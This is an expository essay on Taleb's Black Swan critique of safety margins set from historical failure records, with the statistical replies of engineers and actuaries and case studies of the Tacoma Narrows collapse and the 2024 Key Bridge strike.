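# The Black Swan critique of safety margins set from past failures, and the replies of engineers and actuaries

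## Why past failures can mislead about the next one

A safety margin is the gap between what a system can withstand and what its designers expect it to face. A river authority builds a levee higher than the flood it expects, and an insurer holds more capital than it needs to pay an ordinary year's claims. Designers set most margins from records of past failures. They collect the floods, cracks or losses of earlier decades, take the worst of them or fit a probability distribution to all of them, and add an extra allowance. The result is a design basis, the loads and events that the structure or plant must withstand.

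Fitting a distribution lets the designer state the margin as a return period, the average time between events above a given size. Mello recounts in *Fat-Tailed Distributions in Catastrophe Prediction* that after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the commander of the US Army Corps of Engineers said a storm might exceed the level of protection every 200 or 300 years. That sounds safer than it is, because a 1-in-200 chance each year adds up to about a 22% chance over 50 years. When a return period is longer than the record of measurements, the number comes from the shape of the fitted curve rather than from direct observation.

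When a margin turns out too small, investigators look for the cause and regulators rewrite the rules. This process has made many technologies much safer, but each revision deals with something that has already happened.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who became a professor of risk engineering at New York University, based the best-known critique of the practice on that limit. *The Black Swan* (2007) defines a Black Swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility, has an extreme impact, and is explained only afterwards. Taleb argues that these events cause most of the damage and that margins set from past failures don't account for them. He concludes that designers should focus less on forecasting and more on robustness, the ability to survive damage or error without knowing in advance what will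 cause it. Engineers and actuaries reply that safety factors, spare components, stress tests and capital reserves already provide robustness, and that somebody foresaw most of the disasters later called Black Swans. The dispute covers bridges, airliners, insurance, banks and nuclear plants, and now extends to advanced AI, whose record of failures is only a few years long.

### Taleb's argument

In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), an essay for the website Edge, Taleb describes a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Every meal adds to the turkey's evidence that humans care about its welfare, and on day 1,001 the butcher arrives. The turkey has the most data, and so the most confidence, on the evening before its death. The killing surprises the turkey but not the butcher. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) treats this dependence on the observer as a central property of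 Black Swans, so a disaster can be a Black Swan for the people who set the safety margin and an ordinary risk for a colleague who knew more.

When a quantity has a fat tail, extreme outcomes are common enough for a single one to dominate the total. Wealth has a fat tail and weight has thin tails, so adding Bill Gates to a sample of 1,000 people multiplies their total wealth by more than 100,000, while adding the heaviest person on the planet barely changes their total weight. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* explains the difference by how an extreme total is most likely to arise. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. Under the bell curve, two separate deviations of three standard deviations are about 1,800 times more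 probable than one of six, so ruin usually takes several bad events, whereas under a fat tail one can be enough.

A single enormous deviation rules out thin tails, but even a long record without one cannot rule out fat tails, because a fat-tailed process looks calm most of the time. Taleb therefore treats any process whose structure he does not know as fat-tailed when making decisions. This places almost every new technology in the dangerous category until someone understands it well enough to reclassify it.

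Fat tails do no harm to someone who only cares whether an event happens. Taleb combines the two distinctions into a map with four quadrants:

| | Only the occurrence matters | The size matters too |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Statistics works very well (a casino bet) | Statistics works, with some risk of model error |
| **Fat or unknown tails** | Little harm in being wrong (a yes-or-no bet on a crash) | The fourth quadrant (natural catastrophes, epidemics, borrowed money) |

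Taleb swaps the numbers of the second and third quadrants between versions, but the fourth is always the same. Most safety margins belong in the fourth quadrant when the loss grows with the size of the event, as it does when water comes over a levee.

In that quadrant the estimates are worst where they matter most. Taleb estimates that an observer needs perhaps 3,000 days of data to check that something happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for something that happens once in 5,000 days. Even then the estimate is rough, because an observer who expects to see k events gets a typical relative error of about 1/√k in the estimated rate, which for three events is 58%. For a fixed record, the error therefore grows as the event gets rarer, and if rarer events also do more damage, the largest part of the total loss is the part nobody can estimate. Survivorship makes the problem worse, because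 firms and structures that met the extreme event often drop out of the data. Where data are missing, people rely on theory to judge how rare an event is. In August 2007 a financial economist told *The Wall Street Journal* that markets had just gone through events that "would happen once in 10,000 years", and Taleb pointed out that the man was too young to have learned this from experience.

The last step in Taleb's argument concerns risk managers who take the worst recession or war in history as their estimate of the worst to come. In a passage of *Antifragile* that the blog Farnam Street reproduces, he says they overlook that this event, when it happened, exceeded the worst case known until then. He calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain in the world to be the tallest one he has seen, and gives the Fukushima nuclear plant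 as an example. A planner who sets a levee's height from past flood levels alone makes the same mistake, because estimating probabilities from the raw record gives any flood above its maximum a probability of zero.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on the economics website Econlib (2018) that none of this needs fat tails. Unless people are certain that the worst event ever has already happened, the expected worst event is worse than the worst so far. A reader, Peter Gerdes, replied that this proof covers past and future together, while a designer cares only about the future. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump twice as bad as the Great Depression, and otherwise nothing even a ninth as bad. The expected worst future slump is then less than three tenths as bad as the Depression. Gerdes is right, so the Lucretius problem is useful to a designer only with estimates of how likely the future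 is to beat the record, and by how much.

### A bigger event of a known kind

The examples so far involve two different errors, which require different calculations. When a flood overtops a levee, the planners knew about floods but misjudged their size. The turkey dies in a way that is absent from both the record and the model behind the margin. Taleb's critics and admirers often confuse the two, but he uses a separate term, Grey Swan, for a rare and consequential deviation that still fits the statistical model. He insists that Black Swans are "not about fat tails", which only make them worse.

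For floods, there is an exact answer to the question of how often. Take n past years and the next m years, and assume that all of them are comparable, meaning independent draws from one unchanging distribution. As *Extremes and Records* (2019) sets out for such sequences, each observation is equally likely to be the largest. The largest of the n + m years therefore falls among the future ones with probability

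m / (n + m).

With 100 years of data and a structure meant to last 40, the chance that the worst event on record will be exceeded during the structure's life is 40/140, or 29%. With 30 years of data and a 60-year life, it is 67%. These chances don't depend on the shape of the distribution, so Caplan was right that records are broken exactly as often when the tails are thin as when they are fat.

The 29% is an average over all the records that chance might have produced, and some of those records make the river look safer than it is. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) proves that the distribution function, evaluated at the maximum of a sample, behaves the same way whatever the distribution is. It follows that the true yearly chance of exceeding the maximum of an n-year record is above x with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. For n = 100 and x = 3%, this is about 5%. So for roughly one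 century-long record in twenty, the yearly chance of exceeding the maximum is above 3%, three times what the designer would guess, and the designer cannot tell from the record alone whether it is one of these.

The formula m/(n + m) gives the chance that the next m years will bring an event worse than any in the past n years. Its weak assumption is that past and future years are comparable. Paving a river basin, warming the climate or doubling the number of insured houses makes future years worse than past ones and raises the chance above m/(n + m). New reservoirs upstream lower it.

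By how much the next record beats the old one does depend on the tail. The usual model of a fat tail is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls off as x to the power −a, where a is the tail exponent; a smaller a means a fatter tail. Suppose the record r lies in this part of the distribution. Among events that beat it, the share that exceed some larger x is (r/x)ᵃ. Adding up the excess over r gives an average of r/(a − 1), so the average size of a record-breaking event is

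r + r/(a − 1) = r × a/(a − 1).

For a = 3, events above the record average 1.5 times the record, and for a = 2 they average twice the record. For a = 1.13, the exponent Taleb uses for the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, they average nearly nine times the record. For a = 1 or below, the average is infinite. Under the bell curve, deviations beyond four standard deviations average about 4.2 standard deviations, so a few per cent of extra height would be enough for most of them.

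In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), the technical version of the essay, Taleb measured how far extreme moves overshoot a given threshold in 43 economic variables, such as share indices, metals and currencies. Upward moves of more than 5 times the typical daily move averaged 6.5 times, and those of more than 10 times averaged 13.9. The ratio of average to threshold does not shrink towards 1 as it would under the bell curve, which supports his argument. The paper's text gives higher figures (about 18 for moves beyond 10) that do not match its table. The table's ratio for moves beyond 10 corresponds to an exponent of about 3.6, indicating a tail that is fat but fairly manageable.

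Building to twice the record lowers the chance of an event beyond the margin. With 100 years of data and a 40-year life, that chance falls from 29% to about 5% if a = 3, to about 9% if a = 2, and to 15% if a = 1.2. Generous margins therefore help against bigger events of a known kind, even under fat tails, but how much they help depends on the exponent a, which is hard to estimate. Taleb reports errors of more than 1 in estimates of the exponent for economic variables, and shows that a smaller change in the exponent can multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold more than tenfold.

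### An unseen mechanism

A record of failures can also help estimate the chance that the next failure will come from a mechanism not in the record. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre (*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, 2023). Their estimate is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures, and it needs no assumption about the underlying distribution. If 10 of 50 accidents are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next accident comes from an unseen mechanism is about 10/50, or 20%.

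It works because the next accident is in much the same position as any one accident taken out of the file and compared with the other 49. The mechanism would have been new for the 10 one-off accidents but not for the other 40, so a fifth of the accidents would have surprised somebody who knew all the rest.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the estimate to bound the chance that a software user meets a bug that testers never found. On average, the estimate errs on the high side, because some bugs seen only once are common ones that happened to turn up once. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the mean estimate was 8.1% against a true 7.7%, but the estimate reached or exceeded the truth in only 57% of runs. A regulator who wants a guarantee would have to add a further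 allowance.

Using accident files to estimate the share of accidents from unseen mechanisms raises two more problems. First, the estimate depends on how finely investigators classify accidents. An engineer who splits metal fatigue into six types of crack will find more mechanisms that occurred only once than a colleague who groups them together. Second, the estimate assumes that the next accident comes from the same mix as the last 50, but learning from failures changes that mix. Suppose that 80 of every 100 accidents come from known mechanisms and 20 from unseen ones. If new rules halve the known group and leave the unseen group unchanged, 40 known and 20 unseen accidents remain, and the unseen share rises from 20% to 33%. Engineers in a field that learns well from its failures should therefore expect surprises to make up a growing share of the remaining accidents, even as the total falls.

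The Good-Turing estimate does not account for severity. It counts each accident as one, however much damage it did, so the 20% could represent a fifth of the losses or nearly all of them. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb compares an ordinary air crash, which kills between 100 and 400 people, with a crash that would kill everyone who had ever flown. A count of crashes treats them alike. The a/(a − 1) rule doesn't help either, because it extends the tail of a mechanism that designers have already measured, and they have no measurements for a mechanism they have never seen.

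Sometimes the record contains no failures. When a drug trial ends without a certain side effect, medical statisticians use the rule of three. If each of n tests fails independently with probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 but warns that "zero events detected" does not prove a treatment harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators also rely on the rule, although it sometimes overstates the frequency of a side effect that was not observed.

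After the turkey has lived 1,000 days, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its daily risk of death at 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Over a year that compounds to 1 − 0.997³⁶⁵, or about 67%, so the turkey's record was compatible with a two-in-three chance of dying within the year. Taleb makes a related point in *Appendix II (Very Technical)*: anyone who has estimated a probability cannot consistently put it at zero, because the estimate has an error and the error sets a floor. To lower the bound to one failure in a million plant-years, an industry would need three million plant-years without a failure.

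Even 67% is wrong for the turkey, because the rule assumes a constant hazard, the same small chance of death every day. The farmer plans the slaughter for a feast, so the risk is close to zero for months and close to one in the week before it. The feeding that the turkey counts as evidence of safety is what makes it ready for slaughter. No calculation from the 1,000 days could reveal this. The turkey would have to learn something about farmers, and engineers likewise have to study how a system could fail as well as how often it has.

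### Acting without forecasts

Taleb closes *The Fourth Quadrant* with nine rules for people who cannot forecast the events that matter. The first is to avoid optimisation and learn to love redundancy, meaning spare components, load paths or capital that take over when something fails. Animals have two kidneys and two lungs, though designing only for efficiency would leave them with one of each. Taleb compares redundancy to a financial option because the owner pays for it every year, mostly gets nothing back, and survives the year it is needed. Borrowing, by contrast, raises the return in ordinary years but leaves nothing to absorb an error in the model, which is how he explains the banking losses of 2008.

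Several of Taleb's other rules restate the argument as advice. He advises against predicting remote payoffs, though he accepts predictions of ordinary ones. He also warns against expecting remote events to have a typical size; many people predicted the First World War, but nobody predicted its scale. He rejects most stress testing for the same reason, since a check against one specified severe scenario presupposes that somebody can say how severe a crisis will be. He advises against using standard deviations and similar measures in the fourth quadrant or treating a calm period as evidence of safety, and he recommends allowing for the long time it takes to observe how a fat-tailed process behaves. He also tells people to ask whether surprises are more likely to bring gains or losses, because a biotechnology company's are mostly gains and a bank's are almost all losses. The remaining two rules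 concern incentives and the wording of risks. Managers who collect a bonus every year for risks that surface once in decades will take too many of them. Listeners accept a danger more readily when it is described as "once every thirty years" than as "3% a year", which is a reason for suspicion whenever an official quotes a return period.

The technical paper adds that although nobody can change the distribution of earthquakes or market crashes, it is often possible to limit the harm from an extreme one. An insurance policy with a maximum payout, for example, caps the insurer's loss on that policy, however large the damage. Taleb concedes in a footnote that many capped claims arriving together can look much like an uncapped one. The engineering counterpart would be to limit how much any single failure can destroy, for instance by storing explosives in several small depots far from houses.

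Engineers accept a large part of this and practised it long before Taleb wrote. Structural engineers use a safety factor, the ratio between the load that would cause a given kind of failure and the load they expect in use, and aircraft designers duplicate the systems that a flight depends on. They disagree with Taleb about how to decide the amount of redundancy. Redundancy costs money and adds weight, and an engineer choosing between two pumps and three needs some estimate of how often pumps fail and what a failure costs. The advice to "love redundancy" favours more backups but doesn't specify how many. Redundancy also protects against an unseen mechanism only if that mechanism leaves the backup working. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components that the designer had counted as independent, such as all three pumps.

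### The statisticians' replies

*The American Statistician* gave much of its August 2007 issue to *The Black Swan*. The extracts in the University of St Andrews' *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* are friendlier than the book's insults might suggest. The journal's editors, Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, recommended the book for its stimulating ideas but declined to vouch for its accuracy. They also pointed out that Taleb had made the error he warns against, because he met a few statisticians who ignored outliers, a small and biased sample, and concluded that the whole profession did.

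Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought that the book contained little that was new to statisticians and that Taleb was "maybe 20 percent wrong". He thought the errors ranged from basic mathematical oversights to ignorance of entire subfields, and led Taleb to grossly overstate his case on matters central to statistical practice. One subfield that bears directly on safety margins is extreme value theory, the study of maxima and of events above high thresholds, which hydrologists and insurers use to extrapolate beyond their records. Taleb later replied that the theory doesn't solve the problem, because its results depend on a tail exponent that nobody can measure well enough. This seems too strong for larger events of a known kind, because an uncertain exponent still gives a range, and a designer can build for the bad end of it.

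Robert Lund agreed with the central premise of The Black Swan, that extremes often matter more than averages, but questioned its casino example. Taleb had noted that the largest losses in Las Vegas had nothing to do with gambling, and that one of them followed the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter. Lund asked what the casino was modelling and what its data represented. This is a sound defence of statistics, since a model of roulette isn't meant to predict kidnappings. But it is less useful to the casino's owner, whose reserves have to cover every kind of loss. If he set them from the roulette data, his safety margin would be too small even though the model was correct.

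Taleb's answer in the same issue was milder than the book. He wrote that he criticised statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He praised its success with measurement error, gambling, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, and in uses where an error does little damage, such as psychology experiments, where an outlier counts as one observation and has no further effect. The following year, in *The Fourth Quadrant*, he moved the blame from statisticians to people who take statistical tools out of textbooks without understanding them. He named regulators and risk managers among these people, and said he had never had a disagreement with statisticians.

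## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940: what a safety factor protects against

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State were in much the same position as the casino owner. They allowed for how hard the wind could push on the bridge, but the wind destroyed it in a way their calculation left out. The bridge opened in July 1940 with the third-longest suspension span in the world, and fell four months later in a wind of 42 miles an hour.

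### How suspension bridges grew slender

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables and needs some stiffness of its own, or traffic and wind will bend it too far. Nineteenth-century engineers learned this from collapses. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that John Roebling reviewed the earlier failures before designing his own bridges, saw wind as the greatest danger, and added diagonal cables to limit any motion it might start. Twentieth-century designers considered the diagonal cables redundant and left them out.

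They also had a better theory. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan worked out that the deck and the cables carry vertical loads together, so that on a long span the weight hanging from the cables provides much of the stiffness. Under this "deflection theory", a long, heavy bridge could have a shallower stiffening truss, the steel framework along the deck. STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) describes the effect on New York's bridges. The Williamsburg Bridge (1903), the last major bridge designed by the older method, has a truss 40 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, who translated Melan's work, used a 25-foot truss on the Manhattan Bridge (1909), and Othmar Ammann left the truss out almost entirely on the George Washington Bridge (1931). These bridges stood, which seemed to confirm the theory, but they were all wide and heavy.

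Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, first designed the Tacoma crossing with 25-foot trusses and estimated the cost at $11 million. Federal funders found this too expensive. The state hired Moisseiff, who replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million. The girders' depth was 1/350 of the main span, and the deck's width was 1/72 of it. According to a later article in STRUCTURE, the span was less than half as deep for its length as the Golden Gate Bridge's and about 3.5 times lighter.

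Three engineers who reviewed the design had no time to check the stresses in the cables and girders, but they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They wrote that deflection theory had proved "beyond doubt" that the only limit on a bridge's narrowness was how much sideways movement drivers would tolerate. They also cited the George Washington Bridge as a striking demonstration that a deck could do without a truss. Another reviewer recommended widening the deck, but the state went ahead without widening it.

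### How a moderate wind destroyed the bridge

STRUCTURE gives the design wind as 120 miles an hour. The steady push of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so the 42-mile-an-hour wind on the morning the bridge fell pushed only about an eighth as hard (42²/120² = 0.12). Against this steady push alone, the bridge had a safety factor of about 8.

Early on the morning of November 7, the deck rose and fell in waves, about 38 a minute. Around ten o'clock the motion slowed to 12 cycles a minute and became a twist, with the roadway tilting 45 degrees one way and then the other. Shortly after eleven, most of the main span fell into Puget Sound. The three people caught on the bridge had already crawled to safety.

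Engineers call this motion torsional flutter. A steady wind can drive it without having any rhythm of its own. As the deck tilts, it changes the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushes the deck further in the direction in which it is already turning. The steel then springs back past level and the same thing happens on the other side. In a simplified form, with θ for the angle of twist, the motion follows

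J θ″ + (c − aU) θ′ + k θ = 0,

where J is the deck's rotational inertia, k its stiffness against twisting, c the friction within the structure, U the wind speed, and a a constant that depends on the deck's shape. Friction takes energy out of each swing and the wind puts energy in. Once U exceeds c/a, the bracket turns negative and each swing is larger than the last. The load at which the steel breaks appears nowhere in the equation. A bridge of stronger steel with the same shape, weight and stiffness would have begun to twist at the same wind speed.

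Resonance, in which a regular outside force matches a structure's natural rhythm, doesn't fit the timing of the collapse, although many physics textbooks give it as the explanation. STRUCTURE calculates that eddies would have come off the deck about once a second, whereas the deck was twisting once every four or five seconds. Engineers still disagree about what changed the deck's motion from waves to twisting. The federal investigators thought a slipping cable band had probably started it, while *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) attributes the change to the structure's own nonlinear behaviour.

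The inquiry's report, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff's *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), found the bridge "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces", meaning steady ones. It added that the usual criteria for stiffness under static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints these conclusions.

### A forgotten mechanism

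Moisseiff said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse", so for him it was a Black Swan, but earlier failures could have warned him. Wind had destroyed several nineteenth-century suspension bridges, and *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* lists the Brighton Chain Pier (1836) and the Wheeling Bridge (1854) among those that twisted as they collapsed. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* recounts that four months after Tacoma Narrows fell, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed a century of such failures and concluded that the difficulties were not new and that engineers had forgotten them. The model used to set the safety margin left out twisting in the wind, even though earlier bridges had failed that way. This supports the engineers' claim that most Black Swans were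 foreseeable, but it also reflects badly on the profession for forgetting those failures.

Engineers had also had four months of warning. The deck heaved during construction, and observers later recorded four-foot waves in winds of 3 or 4 miles an hour. A federal field engineer refused to approve the bridge, saying its design had faults, but his superiors overruled him. Eldridge had opposed Moisseiff's changes, but he told a newspaper that the design covered the strain of the bouncing "with a large factor of safety". He was apparently right about the bouncing, since the inquiry found no evidence that the vertical waves had damaged the structure. But the bridge failed by twisting, which his safety factor for bending did not cover.

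### What engineers expect a safety factor to cover

People have probably always built a little stronger than seemed necessary, but numerical safety factors are fairly recent. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) traces the term to an 1858 manual of applied mechanics by William Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. Each factor normally applies to one failure mechanism, so a beam may need one factor against permanent bending and another against metal fatigue.

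Hansson, a philosopher of technology in Stockholm, replies to the sort of criticism Taleb makes by listing what these factors are for. Following the engineers Knoll and Moses, he gives five sources of failure:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- materials worse than the designer foresaw
- an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

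Engineers can describe variation in loads and materials with probability distributions, but even for these they run short of data. Suppose tests show that a steel part has a mean strength of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. With those values, about 16% of parts will have a strength below 180 whether the distribution is normal or lognormal. But the chance of a strength below 120 is 1 in 32,000 under the normal distribution and 1 in 5 million under the lognormal. Engineers would need an enormous number of tests to tell which distribution fits better at such low strengths, where failures happen. Hansson gives this shortage of data as a major reason why engineers often use safety factors even for hazards that they would in theory prefer to treat with probabilities.

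Bad theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are harder still to account for, because a calculation cannot easily correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson gives the example of a ship that is practically unsinkable by the calculations in a risk analysis, and on which lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life saved. He argues that a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

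Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, apply this reasoning to probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers increasingly use to size safety measures by calculating how likely failures are. They find it particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how effective a safety measure is. In most applications, though, the uncertainties are too large for it to give an objective probability of failure. They conclude that safety factors remain indispensable for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability, and that designers should use both methods.

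Engineers have also long held the opposite view. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that strength and load both vary, so no single value of their ratio has much engineering significance, and engineers should use the probability of failure instead. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, accepts that a probabilistic analysis should in principle handle every uncertainty, but observes that practising engineers still add robustness measures and quality checks. A complete analysis would need a probability for failure mechanisms nobody has thought of, and there is no obvious way to estimate it.

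### A worked example

Take a part whose strength has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, under a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Both follow the bell curve and vary independently. The safety factor, measured on the averages, is 2. The part fails when the load exceeds the strength, so what matters is the difference between them, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of

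√(20² + 20²) = 28.3.

Failure therefore requires a deviation of 100/28.3 = 3.5 times the standard deviation. Engineers call this number the reliability index. If deviations follow a bell curve, the chance of failure is about 1 in 5,000.

Actual building codes aim for something similar. The Eurocodes, Europe's structural standards, have a target index of 3.8 over 50 years, or about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculate that designs following the codes average about 3.5 to 3.7, depending on which of three load formulas a country adopts. But under one formula the index ranges from 2.4 to 4.5 across design situations, or failure chances from about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 300,000.

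Now suppose there is also an unseen mechanism with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the part, however strong it is. The total chance of failure becomes about 1 in 830. Raising the mean strength by half, to 300, lifts the safety factor to 3 and the index to 7.1, and the chance of failure from ordinary loads drops below one in a trillion. But the total chance of failure falls by only about a sixth, to 1 in 1,000, and further strengthening cannot reduce it.

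Hansson's list is more convincing for a different kind of surprise. Suppose the unseen mechanism, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000, reduces the part's mean strength by 40%, as hidden corrosion or an arithmetic error might. The weakened part then fails 24% of the time if its original mean strength was 200, but only 0.2% of the time if it was 300.

| Mean strength | Ordinary loads only | With a mechanism that ignores strength | With a mechanism that removes 40% of strength |
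|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 300 | below 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 430,000 |

So a safety factor protects against unknown mechanisms and human error, provided they reduce strength or add load. It does little against a mechanism like flutter, which does not act through the ratio of strength to load, and the designer cannot know beforehand which kind of threat a structure will face.

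There is some evidence that errors outside the calculation matter more than errors inside it. According to The Happy Pontist (2010), a blog on bridge engineering, Scheer found hardly any collapses in the book *Failed Bridges* that more detailed calculation could have prevented. Often the designers had never considered the relevant possibility. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as the new European codes arrived, also warned that too much emphasis on safety factors hides the real risk, which is gross error in design or construction.

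Extra steel can also protect a bridge by accident. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design told WSDOT that its 25-foot trusses would have kept the bridge stable in the wind that destroyed Moisseiff's. Eldridge wanted the trusses to resist strong winds but had no theory of flutter. The older, cruder calculations required deep trusses, whose stiffness happened to suppress twisting. When deflection theory showed that much of this steel was unnecessary for vertical loads, designers removed it and unknowingly removed that protection too. This is probably the best case for Taleb's rule against optimisation. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep and looks much like the suspension bridges built before deflection theory.

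Engineers also revised their methods, a process this report calls failure feedback. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* describes an advisory board of leading bridge engineers that studied wind effects from 1942 to 1954, alongside wind-tunnel tests at the University of Washington. The US government now requires a wind-tunnel analysis for every bridge built with federal money. Engineers still use deflection theory, but they add a check for aerodynamic stability.

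### A major collapse every thirty years?

Tacoma Narrows is one of the collapses behind a well-known claim about how engineers forget. In 1977 Paul Sibly, who had written his doctoral thesis on structural failures, and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, noticed that major bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart. Discover lists the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne (1970), with gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years.

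Sibly was interested in failures that happen when engineers extend an existing design to new situations. A type of bridge succeeds, later designers make it longer or lighter, and an effect that was negligible in the early examples causes a failure. The government inspector disliked the Dee Bridge's trussed cast-iron girders, but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge collapsed the year after he approved it. Petroski took up the pattern and suggested that 30 years is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers who remember the last disaster to be replaced by engineers who don't.

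Petroski also forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000, as the Geophysical Institute in Alaska reported at the time. None did, but in American Scientist he counted the prediction as fulfilled because London's Millennium footbridge had closed three days after it opened in June 2000. Its designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not for the small sideways push of each step. When the bridge began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The closure fits Sibly's account of how designs go wrong, but it wasn't the collapse of a cable-stayed bridge that Petroski had forecast. Discover suggests that a collapse in 2007 was the predicted one, seven years late, but a forecast that either event can satisfy is hard to get wrong.

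Five dates are also much weaker evidence than they look. If the first is fixed at 1847 and the last at 1970, and the other three fall at random between them, all four gaps will be between 28 and 33 years only about once in 4,000 tries. But that calculation is right only if Sibly and Walker had no choice about which failures to count. If 30 other failures had happened at random dates in the period, there would be 4,060 ways to pick three of them, and on average one of those picks would be as regular as their series. Brady reports in *The 30 year failure cycle* that Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents. They had engineering reasons for their choices, so the regularity isn't necessarily an artefact of selection, but it can't support a forecast. Their account of overconfidence after repeated success doesn't depend on the 30-year period and is more useful.

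### The Francis Scott Key Bridge, 2024

Failure feedback can also fall short when engineers remember the lesson. In May 1980 a 609-foot cargo ship hit a pier of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida during a sudden storm. Part of the bridge fell into Tampa Bay and 35 people died. The collapse led to research on ship impacts and, in 1991, to a design guide from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recounts this history in *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

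The guide includes a method for estimating how often ships will cause a bridge to collapse. For each pier, an engineer multiplies the number of ships passing each year by the chance that a ship goes off course, the chance that it then hits the pier, the chance that the impact causes a collapse, and a factor that accounts for protective structures. The total for all piers is the expected number of collapses per year, which for an essential bridge should stay below 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years. The method doesn't require a long record of collapses, because the estimate is based on ship traffic and the strength of the piers.

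New bridges on the main US highways have to meet this kind of standard. AASHTO only recommends the calculation for bridges designed before 1991, and neither AASHTO nor the Federal Highway Administration can require an owner to do it. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977, and its owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, never did the calculation.

The history of Baltimore's Key Bridge was reassuring. In 1980 a 390-foot container ship, the *Blue Nagoya*, lost steering and hit one of the main piers. The concrete and timber fender around the pier stopped the ship, and the columns suffered only minor damage. The owner rebuilt the fender to its original specification. Ships grew over the next four decades, and the 984-foot *Dali* displaced about ten times as much as the *Blue Nagoya*. At a harbour safety meeting in 2006, a representative of the owner said that the bridge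 was not designed to withstand a large ship. The subject recurred in the committee's minutes for years, but no action followed.

On March 26, 2024, the *Dali* lost power and steering on its way out of Baltimore and hit the same pier. The NTSB traced the blackout to a loose signal wire, which a badly placed label had kept from seating properly in its terminal. The impact force was more than four times the pier's sideways strength, and the collapse killed six highway workers. The NTSB later did the calculation that the owner had not done, using recent ship traffic, and got 0.0029 collapses a year, almost 30 times the threshold. At that rate, the chance of a collapse over 50 years is about 14%, nearly 2,000 times the Eurocodes' target for the same period.

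The Maryland authority blames the collapse solely on the *Dali*, CBS News reported, and says the bridge complied with its federal permits, according to Equipment World. The wiring fault and the permits are real, but neither does much to justify the bridge's safety margin. Most of the ship strikes on bridges that the NTSB reviewed for 2002 to 2023 did not involve a loss of power or steering. Storms and human mistakes also send ships off course, and a well-protected pier helps whatever the cause.

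Protecting the Key Bridge might well have been worth the money too. The Delaware Memorial Bridge's eight new dolphins, large rock-filled cylinders that stop or deflect ships, cost about $90 million to $100 million. Replacing the Key Bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. At an annual collapse probability of 0.0029, the lower figure gives an expected loss of about $12 million a year. Protection at the Delaware price that stopped every ship would therefore have paid for itself in about eight years, even without counting the value of lives. The NTSB cautions that costs at one bridge don't transfer directly to another.

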